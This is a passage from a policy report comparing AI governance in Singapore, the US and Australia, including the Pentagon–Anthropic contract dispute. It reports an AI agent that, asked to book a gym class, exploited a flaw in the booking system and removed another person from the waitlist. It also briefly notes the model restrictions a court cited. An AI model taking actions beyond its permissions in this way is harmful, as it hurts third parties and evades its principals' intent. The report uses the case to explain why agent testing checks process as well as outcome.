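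IMDA leaves the choice of fairness measure to the system's owner. The checklist suggests a decision tree for choosing one, and the owner should document how it chose. An auditor who reads that document could spot a lender that ran several tests and reported only the one it passed, which a business partner could not do from the final score alone. Business units within a large company could also each complete the fairness section honestly but use incompatible measures. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, studied a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units and found that it struggled to translate abstract principles into working practices.

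Real lenders also do not know how many of the applicants they refused would have repaid, so the "ground truth" in the test is partly an estimate.

### Generative AI and agents

The original software worked on models that predict a number or category. In May 2024 the foundation launched Project Moonshot, a separate tool for applications built on large language models. It runs benchmarks, which are sets of questions with scored answers, and supports red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. IMDA and the foundation added generative AI to the main checklist in 2025.

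The Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025 paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist firms that tested their applications. Twelve of the applications served the organisations' own staff, and most had a person checking the output. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that participants rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to test the content safety of applications open to outsiders. Most wrote test data for their own use case because they had no suitable dataset. They judged the results mainly through human reviewers or another language model, which is cheaper but needs people to check its judgements. Participants found it useful to test intermediate steps as well as final answers.

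These findings count against using one standard test for each principle. If a hospital and an airport need different test data, their scores are not comparable, even when both report under the same heading. Most deployers were concerned about accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules specific to their use, and content safety, which differs somewhat from the list of principles. Because the participants volunteered, the pilot is better evidence of how companies that are willing to test do so than of how AI products in general perform.

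IMDA drew on the pilot for its voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The draft covered the risks of false statements, undesirable content, data disclosure and hostile prompts. The final version added bias in decision-making, which partly fills the gap in fairness tests for generative AI. From July 2025, the foundation continued the trials as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

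A second starter kit, for AI agents, followed in October 2026. Agents carry out tasks with little supervision, so they can reach a correct result in a bad way without anyone noticing. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes how an agent in Australia, told to book a gym class, exploited a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the agent had secured a place could have recorded a success. Testers using the new kit also examine the agent's tools, the data it accessed, its decisions and whether it kept to its permissions.

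On the same day, IMDA announced the first five testing firms that the foundation had accredited: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation lasts a year and, as AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports, recognises competence in specific kinds of testing. It makes outside checks more credible, but Resaro is also one of the foundation's nine premier members, so the foundation has a tie to a firm it accredited. The scheme also covers only technical testing, so it does not help a company that wants an outsider to verify its documents on accountability or human oversight.

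### Mappings to NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

A company that sells in several countries may be asked for evidence under several frameworks. IMDA has therefore published "crosswalks", tables that match AI Verify items to provisions in other frameworks. It produced the first with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. In that table (NIST, 2023), the provision that risk policies be in place, transparent and effective corresponds to items under nine AI Verify headings, from transparency to human oversight. A second table (NIST, 2025) covers the NIST framework's supplement on generative AI.

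The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) does the same for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Independent auditors can certify companies under this standard. The foundation presents AI Verify as an inexpensive way to demonstrate alignment with the standard.

The crosswalks can save a company from collecting the same evidence twice, but a match means only that two items address similar topics. A completed AI Verify checklist is not an ISO certificate, and a company could have a document for every matched item and still carry out its risk policy badly. The tables also go out of date. For example, the 2024 crosswalk matches the ISO controls on internal roles and reporting of concerns to three accountability items, including 9.4, but item 9.4 in the 2025 checklist is about retiring AI systems safely. The 2023 and 2024 tables refer to a twelfth heading,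 "organisational considerations", that the current edition no longer has.

### Who uses it, and whether anyone must

No general rule in Singapore obliges a company to use AI Verify. The law firm HSF Kramer finds no AI-specific legislation in force, and Lim, in *Assurance as Infrastructure*, writes that the government relies on existing laws in areas such as data protection and online safety while it monitors whether a general AI law is necessary. AI Verify can supply evidence of compliance with those laws. It specifies what a company should do and what an assessor can inspect, but it is not an operational requirement because companies have no obligation or deadline to use it. A regulator or a large customer could make it one by demanding a completed report before approving or buying a system.

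AI Verify comes closest to being a requirement in finance. In April 2025 the AI Verify Foundation added Veritas, a set of assessment tools for financial firms, to the software. The foundation says this lets firms meet testing requirements of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator. A bank may therefore have a regulatory reason to use AI Verify, although the software itself remains voluntary.

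Elsewhere the incentive is mostly commercial. The foundation had about 200 member organisations in 2025, but membership does not show that a company has tested anything, and many of the best-known members sell AI services or helped design the framework. In the sandbox, regulators may observe tests, but participants can keep them out, and regulators are not expected to offer any assurance that a tested product complies with the law. These terms make it easier for a company to take part but limit what it gains.

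The government may still add obligations. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported in October that ministers were considering firmer measures as AI systems became more autonomous.

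## US federal rules for buying and using AI

The United States has a direct route from AI principles to requirements, because a president can order federal agencies to manage AI in a particular way and the agencies can pass conditions on to vendors through contracts. Singapore's regulators, by contrast, can only encourage companies to use AI Verify. As an OECD member, the United States adhered to the OECD AI Principles in May 2019, but this gave no agency a task. Over the next seven years, presidents issued their own principles, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, turned them into instructions. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, calls documents like these instructions "intermediate instruments", which convert high-level principles into structures and procedures.

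The table shows where each text stood in December 2026.

| Text | What triggers the duty | If an agency or vendor fails | Status | Link to the OECD text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13960 (December 2020) | Civilian agencies' use of AI | Agency fixes or retires the system | In force | Resembling |
| M-24-10 (March 2024) | Uses that affect rights or safety | Agency stops using the AI | Replaced April 2025 | Resembling |
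| M-24-18 (September 2024) | Purchases of AI | Ordinary contract remedies | Replaced April 2025 | Resembling |
| M-25-21 (April 2025) | "High-impact" uses | Agency stops using the AI | In force | Resembling |
| M-25-22 (April 2025) | Purchases of AI | Ordinary contract remedies | In force | Resembling |
| M-26-04 (December 2025) | Purchases of large language models | Agency may end the contract | In force until 11 December 2027, unless OMB extends it | None evident |

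### Principles and inventories, 2020

President Trump signed *Executive Order 13960* (2020) near the end of his first term. It sets nine principles for civilian agencies' use of AI. Agencies must use AI lawfully, and only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. Their systems must be accurate, secure and understandable to experts and users. Agencies must also document their systems, make particular people responsible for them, test them regularly, tell Congress and the public how they use them, and enforce safeguards. Several of the principles have the same kind of qualifier as the OECD values, such as "as appropriate" or "to the extent practicable".

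The checkable part of the order is an inventory. Each agency had to list its non-classified and non-sensitive uses of AI, including planned ones, within 180 days of the council of federal chief information officers settling the format, and every year after that. Within 120 days of finishing the list, the agency had to publish it as far as practicable and plan either to bring each non-compliant system into line or to retire it. The order does not cover the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, research, or AI inside common products such as word processors. It has no waiver procedure, and agencies had little need for one, because they only had to "strive" to carry out their plans within 180 days, with the resources they already had. Nobody outside government can sue to enforce the order.

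The order resembles the OECD text in asking for transparency, accountability, security and traceability, but the president did not mention the OECD. He named as forerunners the ethical principles that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had adopted earlier in 2020, and the White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government* names the same ones. The order also takes its definition of AI from a 2018 defence law, although Congress was copying the OECD's definition into the National AI Initiative Act at about the time of the order. The order calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that does not work as intended, and the OECD added a comparable passage only in 2024.

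### The 2024 memoranda

In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress directed OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI by September 2021. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) came out on 28 March 2024, two and a half years late. It was based on that act and on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

Each agency had 60 days to appoint a Chief AI Officer, a senior official responsible for coordinating AI and managing its risks, and 180 days to publish a compliance plan. The two dozen largest agencies also had to set up a governance board under their deputy head within 60 days and publish an AI strategy within a year. The strictest duties applied to AI that affected people's rights or safety, and OMB listed uses that it presumed to fall into those categories. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to follow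 minimum practices for these uses or stop using the AI.

An agency could ask OMB to extend the deadline by up to a year, or its Chief AI Officer could waive a practice for a particular use. The officer had to explain in writing why following the practice would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. M-24-18, which OMB issued that September, applied the same approach to purchasing, so that agencies would get the information they needed from vendors to follow the practices.

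### What changed in April 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, but the memoranda stayed in force until OMB replaced both on 3 April. When the White House (2025) announced the new ones, it quoted an official who blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for slow adoption. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, nevertheless kept the Chief AI Officers, the annual inventories and the public compliance plans. It halved the time for writing an AI strategy to 180 days and allowed smaller agencies to appoint a slightly more junior Chief AI Officer.

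OMB also merged the two categories of AI into one, "high-impact" AI. A use qualifies if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects any of the areas OMB lists, including civil rights; access to housing, credit or government services; health and safety; and critical infrastructure (Federal Budget IQ, *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*). Some uses are presumed to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis and the allocation of care in public insurance, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. But each agency decides which of its uses meet the definition, so an agency that reads it narrowly has fewer duties.

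Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed the new minimum practices. Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* counts seven such practices.

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test in a real-world context | Test before deployment | Kept |
| Impact assessment | Required before use | Required before use | Kept |
| Independent evaluation | A separate practice | A review within the impact assessment | Merged |
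| Risks after release | Separate duties to monitor, re-evaluate and mitigate | One duty to monitor | Merged |
| Staff training and human oversight | Two practices | Two practices | Kept |
| Discrimination | Assess effects on equity, reduce discrimination and keep monitoring for it | No separate practice; the impact assessment covers civil rights | Dropped as a duty of its own |
| Consultation | Affected communities and the public | End users and the public | New meaning |
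| Public notice about the system | Plain-language notice | No separate practice | Dropped, though inventories remain |
| Notice to a person whom a decision harms | Required for AI affecting rights | None | Dropped |
| Human review and appeal | Required for AI affecting rights | Required for all high-impact AI | Kept and widened |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Required for AI affecting rights, where practicable | None | Dropped |

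*OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that the two generations of memos "share the same DNA". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told IAPP that the new memos refined what was already in place. That is a fair description of the rules for managing AI, but it fits the protections for individuals less well. People can still appeal against a decision, but an agency no longer has to tell those it has harmed that AI played a part, and people who don't know this are unlikely to appeal on that ground. The OECD's transparency value covers both notice and appeal, since it asks that people be able to understand an AI output and challenge it.

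The 2024 practices also required agencies to check fairness by looking for significant differences in how well a system worked for different groups. The seven current practices do not require that comparison, although discrimination remains illegal.

The Chief AI Officer can still grant waivers on much the same grounds, and agencies must report them publicly. In both versions, this officer must also promote AI within the agency. If a high-impact system falls short, the agency must suspend it until the system complies, or stop using it permanently if the agency cannot adequately reduce the risks. OMB set no fine or other penalty.

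M-25-22, the purchasing memo, covers solicitations (formal invitations to bid) issued from about the end of September 2025. Contracts must bar vendors from training commercially available models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent, and agencies must guard against dependence on a single supplier. Agencies should also prefer American AI, a preference with no counterpart in the OECD values.

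### "Unbiased" AI and what vendors must hand over

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that set two principles for the large language models agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers do not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) implements the order.

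For any solicitation issued after 11 December 2025, the agency must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, meaning a summary of such matters as training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

If the planned use justifies it, an agency can ask for more information, such as the instructions that steer the model's answers or the results of tests that pair similar prompts on political topics. It can also ask whether the developer altered the model to comply with a foreign government's regulation, so a vendor that adapted its model to the EU's AI Act might have to disclose this.

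Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Where practicable, they should also amend existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. The OMB memo has no waiver procedure, but it exempts models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences and does not bind national security systems. Agencies should make the requirements material to payment, so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

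This is one of the clearest operational requirements in the chain, because it specifies who must comply, which documents they must provide, a date and a sanction. Officials can easily check whether the documents arrived, but not whether a model is neutral. OMB set no test or score for neutrality, and the officials who judge it work for an administration with its own political views. Japan's ministries also use purchasing to question vendors, but their standard forms have a different emphasis.

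The meaning of "bias" changed. In 2024 OMB was mainly concerned that an AI system might treat groups of people unequally, as in the loan example above. M-26-04 is about political slant in text. A chatbot could satisfy both of M-26-04's principles and still give worse service to people who write in poor English.

### How far agencies complied

The best evidence comes from the inventories, for which agencies only had to list their uses of AI. In December 2023, three years after the president ordered the inventories, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 had given complete information for every use. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors, and some entries were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

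Agencies reported more AI uses after M-24-10. In December 2024 they published more than 1,700 uses and marked 227 of them, about 13%, as affecting rights or safety. In July 2025 GAO compared 11 agencies and found that their reported uses had risen from 571 to 1,110 in a year, and those involving generative AI from 32 to 282. Some of this growth must come from better record-keeping rather than wider use. The agencies also decided for themselves which uses affected rights or safety, and an inventory does not show whether an agency put a risky system in the wrong category.

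Agencies have also been slow with purchasing rules. The US Department of Energy (2026) issued an acquisition letter on the unbiased AI principles in May, two months after OMB's deadline, though it may have instructed its buyers in other ways before then. A published inventory or letter does not prove that anyone tested a system or changed it because of the test.

These figures cover agencies' routine management duties. Agencies moved much faster in February 2026, when the president ordered them to stop using one company's products.

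### The Pentagon and Anthropic

OMB's memoranda do not govern national security systems, so the Pentagon sets its own terms. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not accept the provision in full. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes in detail what followed.

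American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions turned Anthropic's principles into definite duties, but they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

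In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" for a new deployment. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that legality was not a sufficient limit on surveillance, because AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

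The Pentagon objected to a private company restricting lawful military operations. Hegseth said that other vendors had not raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later said its leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. He also complained that Anthropic had used the press during private talks and had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. In court, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026),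 from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues similarly that the military cannot be certain what it can rely on if a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated the company as a danger and the second as indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The agencies that manage federal purchasing and personnel cut off access that day, and the Treasury and others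 followed within a week. Trump's order was far easier to carry out than the nine principles of 2020 because it specified exactly what every agency had to stop using.

The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two statutes, which led to two court cases, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The cases had opposite outcomes.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a prior hearing and had exceeded the 2010 statute on supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic might have a backdoor into deployed models and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The judge also cited an email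 that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, a day after the designation, saying that the two sides were "very close". She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but objected to the penalties that went beyond that choice.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on supply chain security. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. According to the California judgment, one such episode occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic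 resolved it promptly.

The courts applied different laws and also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The appeals court thought the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's opinions on regulating AI. If the appeals court is right, a vendor that insists on its own safety limits risks exclusion from all military work, including as a subcontractor. Anthropic made that argument when it asked the full court to rehear the case, Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. It filed the petition on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

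The petition was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the label under the 2018 law stands, and the military and its contractors may not use Claude.

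## Australia's voluntary guardrails and the dropped plan to make them binding

Purchasing rules like the American ones do not apply to companies that don't sell to the government. Binding those companies usually takes legislation, which Australia's government began to prepare in 2024. It published voluntary guidance listing ten duties for organisations that build or use AI, and consulted on making a nearly identical list binding in high-risk settings. It dropped the binding version in December 2025.

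### From ethics principles to ten guardrails

Australia adopted the OECD AI Principles in May 2019 and published its own AI Ethics Principles that November. The eight Australian principles are voluntary and largely overlap with the OECD's five values. The main difference is that Australia has separate principles for privacy and for contestability, which is people's ability to challenge what an AI system does to them. The OECD treats contestability as part of transparency.

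Australia's AI principles resemble the OECD Recommendation but are probably not based on it. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, released a draft for comment in April 2019, a month before the OECD Council adopted the Recommendation. Officials may still have drawn on the OECD text when they revised the draft.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the ten guardrails in its *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (September 2024). It broke each one into numbered tasks, such as naming a person to oversee complaints. The standard is mainly for "deployers", organisations that use AI to provide a product or service, because they make up most of the Australian businesses using AI. Each guardrail also has purchasing advice to help deployers pass duties on to their suppliers by contract.

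The department cited both the AI Ethics Principles and the Bletchley Declaration, but only to support a general "human-centred approach". Bletchley concerns the most capable models, whereas the department's worked examples include a shop's facial recognition system and software that detects warehouse accidents. The department named the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as its most important sources, and cited such standards for its requirements. The requirements are therefore based more on technical standards than on any declaration by governments.

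### The proposal for binding guardrails

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' proposals paper *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) opened for comment on the day the voluntary standard came out. Nine of its ten proposed mandatory guardrails closely matched the voluntary ones. The proposal replaced the tenth voluntary guardrail, on engaging with the people affected, with conformity assessments, which are formal checks that a system meets the rules. Abbott (2024), in *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, highlighted duties to test models, keep humans in the loop and let people challenge automated decisions.

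The government had not settled what kind of law to use. ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024), from a research centre with three members on the expert group behind the proposal, lists three options:

- add the guardrails to existing regulatory frameworks as needed
- pass a framework law that adapts existing regulation across the economy
- pass a new AI law for the whole economy

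The consultation lasted four weeks, and the government had published 275 submissions by mid-October. In November 2024 a Senate committee recommended the third option. But the minister responsible, Ed Husic, left the ministry after the May 2025 election. That August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the binding guardrails until reviews had identified any gaps in existing law.

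The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The law firm MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* reports that the plan included no standalone AI Act and did not mandate the proposed guardrails. The government would rely on existing law and a new AI Safety Institute, which would have A$29.8 million over four years to test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators. In its April 2026 reply to the Senate committee, the Australian Government (2026) wrote that the institute "will not be a regulator".

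### What the six practices left out

On 21 October 2025, six weeks before the plan, the government replaced the ten guardrails with six practices. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) comes in a short version for organisations starting to use AI and a long one for specialists. The centre, a government body that helps industry adopt AI, extended the advice to developers and added templates for an AI policy and a register of systems. The table compares the guardrails with the short version.

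| Guardrail, 2024 | Place in the 2025 short version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish an accountability process | Practice 1 | Keeps a senior owner and a policy; drops publication and the strategy for regulatory compliance |
| 2. Manage risks | Practice 3 | Kept, with a screening step for unacceptable uses |
| 3. Govern data and protect systems | One item in practice 5 | Shortened |
| 4. Test and monitor | Practice 5 | Kept, without acceptance criteria |
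| 5. Enable human control | Practice 6 | Kept, with points where a person can pause or shut down the system |
| 6. Tell people about AI | Practice 4 | Kept |
| 7. Let people challenge AI | One item in practice 2 | Strength of the process depends on the impact |
| 8. Share information with suppliers and customers | Items in practices 1 and 4 | Drops the detailed list of what to share |
| 9. Keep records for outsiders to check | One item in practice 4 | Becomes a register, with no mention of outsiders |
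| 10. Engage the people affected | Practice 2 | Kept, without the words on diversity and inclusion |

According to the National AI Centre, the long version includes everything in the 2024 standard. The losses therefore mainly affect organisations that read only the short version, and these are likely to be small.

Guardrails 7 and 9 show how the wording moved at each step.

| Step | Challenging AI | Keeping records |
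|---|---|---|
| Ethics principles, 2019 | People significantly affected should have a timely way to challenge AI | No separate principle |
| Voluntary standard, 2024 | Organisations "must provide processes" for challenges | Records "to allow third parties to assess compliance" |
| Binding proposal, 2024 | Nearly the same duty, binding in high-risk settings | Nearly the same duty, plus conformity assessments |
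| Six practices, 2025 | "Create contestability channels" | "Create and maintain an AI register" |
| National AI Plan, 2025 | No new duty | No new duty |

The guardrail on challenges changed fairly little. In 2024 the department asked organisations to set out how people could complain and get a response, and to document how they reviewed complaints. In 2025 the centre asked for channels whose strength matches the seriousness of the impact. A shop with a simple chatbot therefore doesn't need an appeals office, but each company decides how serious its own impact is. The centre still told organisations to make sure they can "set things right" for someone an AI system has harmed.

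The guardrail on records lost more detail. The 2024 inventory listed 11 entries for each system, including its datasets, test results, known risks and the people accountable for it. The 2025 register covers all AI systems, how the organisation uses them and "any other important information". The department had wanted records that third parties could use to assess compliance, while the short version recommends documentation so that an organisation can audit itself. Outsiders need the older kind of record to check whether a company kept its promises.

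Companies also lost a reason to follow the standard. In 2024, the department had told them that the standard indicated what future legislation might look like and that their records might feed into mandatory conformity assessments, so they could treat the work as early preparation for a law. After December 2025, their remaining reasons were customers' trust, their own risk management and existing legal duties.

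### How many companies follow the advice

No company has to report on its use of the guardrails or the six practices, so the evidence of their use comes from surveys. The main one is the Responsible AI Index, which the research firm Fifth Quadrant produces for the National AI Centre. According to the law firm Maddocks, 78% of respondents to the 2025 index agreed with statements about ethical AI performance, but only 29% had implemented responsible AI practices. The index placed 12% in its "Leading" category for implementation.

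The government had quoted the same figures, 78% and 29%, when it launched the voluntary standard. They came from the 2024 index, which surveyed about 400 executives. The figures may therefore describe companies before the guardrails existed, in which case they cannot show whether the guardrails had any effect. Executives were also reporting on their own organisations and had some reason to answer generously, so the real gap between agreement and practice could be wider than 49 percentage points.

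### The arguments over existing law

The government argues that Australia already regulates much of what AI can do wrong. *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the National AI Plan from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes existing laws as largely technology-neutral, meaning they apply whatever tool a company uses. Regulators for medicines, banking and consumer protection know their own fields, and the government can amend a particular law when a gap appears. In August 2024, for instance, it clarified that the offence of sharing sexual material without consent covers images made with AI. A Treasury review also found that consumers have the same strong protections for AI products as for other goods and services. The government also wants to avoid friction with other countries' rules and give businesses certainty.

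In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, welcomed the plan, arguing that AI's uses are so diverse and complex that it made sense to look for gaps in the law first. AIIA's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), from an association of technology companies, supported clear, risk-based regulation as long as it stayed flexible enough to allow innovation.

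Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) noted in *Taking responsibility* that the government had recognised that the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) agreed in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, a submission by 13 academics. A year later ministers called the same body of law robust, so critics could cite the government's own earlier judgement against them. The Treasury review supports the ministers on consumer law, and other reviews covered health care and medical devices, but the 2024 judgement was about the whole system.

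The main disagreement is over whether the law should act before harm or after it. Some existing laws are preventive, such as the duty to take reasonable steps to secure personal data. Others, including those on negligence and discrimination, mostly help people who already know something has gone wrong. If a bank's model rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin, the bank has broken the law. But a rejected applicant may not know that a model was involved, and the bank holds the evidence. The binding guardrails would have required the bank to tell applicants it was using a model, consider their challenges to its decisions and keep records that an outsider could examine. This would have made existing discrimination law easier to use without changing what it forbids.

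Another critic compared the plan to regulating drones with road rules, because AI agents carry out tasks as well as producing text. *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia*, published in The Policymaker, argued that pausing the guardrails would make Australia a "regulation-taker" and repeat the mistake of regulating social media only in hindsight. The University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute argued that productivity gains would not reach individuals unless the government regulated proactively (UTS, 2025). In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, academics called the decision out of step with public opinion.

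These arguments support disclosure and record-keeping duties more strongly than they support a single AI law. Parliament could impose both duties by amending privacy or consumer law, and adapting existing laws was the first of the government's three options in 2024.

### Binding rules since the plan

One such duty takes effect on 10 December 2026. From then on, the Privacy Act will require organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of substantially automated decisions they make that affect people's rights or interests, and what kinds of personal information they use for them. This is an operational requirement because anyone can check a company's privacy policy. It resembles guardrail 6, but Parliament passed it in 2024 as part of a separate reform of privacy law. It is also narrower, because people affected by these decisions get no individual notice or new right to challenge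 them, and the Act exempts most small businesses. The government is still considering a right to ask how such a decision was made.

In July 2026 ministers returned to AI safety with the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. It promises a "digital duty of care" that would make AI companies build in safety and deal with potential harm in advance. It also promises further work on privacy, workplaces and consumer law. Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, welcomed the renewed energy but questioned whether the plan was coherent. Like the guardrails, the duty of care would be preventive, but the ministers gave no date for it.

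The government has a firmer timetable for rules about infrastructure. On 15 July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory standards for large data centres. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) explains that operators would have to put as much power into the grid as they use and meet efficiency requirements for power and water. The government intends to legislate in early 2027, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026). The law would also set conditions for training AI models in Australia. For these, PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper from the prime minister's department, proposes investment in local skills and support for writers and artists. Binding AI rules may be arriving first for data centres partly because an inspector can check electricity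 use far more easily than the adequacy of a company's appeals process.

Australia is not unusual in keeping most of its rules for AI models voluntary. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that only 22% of such provisions were in binding law.

### What government agencies must do

Australian federal agencies have AI duties that private companies do not. The Digital Transformation Agency's policy on AI in government took effect in September 2024, the month the voluntary standard appeared. It gave agencies 90 days to name an official accountable for carrying it out and six months to publish a statement on how they use AI. A second version, from December 2025, also requires a register of AI uses, a named owner for each use, and impact assessments. The register closely resembles a task in guardrail 9, and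 the named owner closely resembles one in guardrail 5, but both guardrails are voluntary for companies.

The public statements are the easiest part to check. The Australian Electoral Commission, for example, explains where it uses AI in running elections and where it does not. The industry department's statement, which the Australian National University's ANU Cybernetics reproduces, commits the department to the six practices it recommends to businesses. These statements are still the agencies' own accounts of what they do. *The growth of AI use amongst government agencies* (Haddon, 2026) reports that Parliament's audit committee has separately examined how public bodies use and govern AI.

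Agencies' purchases must comply with the government's protective security framework, which sets requirements for authorising AI systems. The Digital Transformation Agency also supplies optional model contract clauses on AI. Australia has no equivalent to the American rule requiring language model vendors to provide a fixed set of documents.

The agency rules are also administrative policy, not statute, and they do not cover defence or the intelligence agencies. The Robodebt scandal gave the government a strong reason to legislate on automated decisions. Between 2015 and 2019, an automated scheme unlawfully demanded repayments from welfare recipients based on averages of their annual income. A royal commission recommended legal reform in 2023, and the government accepted, but in July 2026 ministers were still planning to develop a legal framework for automated decisions.

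## The G7 code as a company reporting questionnaire

Australian companies don't have to report whether they follow the government's six practices, so the evidence comes from surveys. The Hiroshima code has a public record because organisations describe what they do about its 11 actions on an OECD form, the Hiroshima reporting framework. The form's link to the code is graded as cited because each section lists the actions it covers.

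### From 11 actions to 39 questions

The G7's digital ministers promised in the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024 to develop ways of monitoring the code. According to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), published by the UK government, a G7 working group then passed the task to the OECD, and the G7 leaders backed the plan at their Apulia summit.

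The OECD prepared the draft questionnaire with G7 governments and outside experts. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 contributing organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.) Several of the companies that later answered the questions had therefore helped write them.

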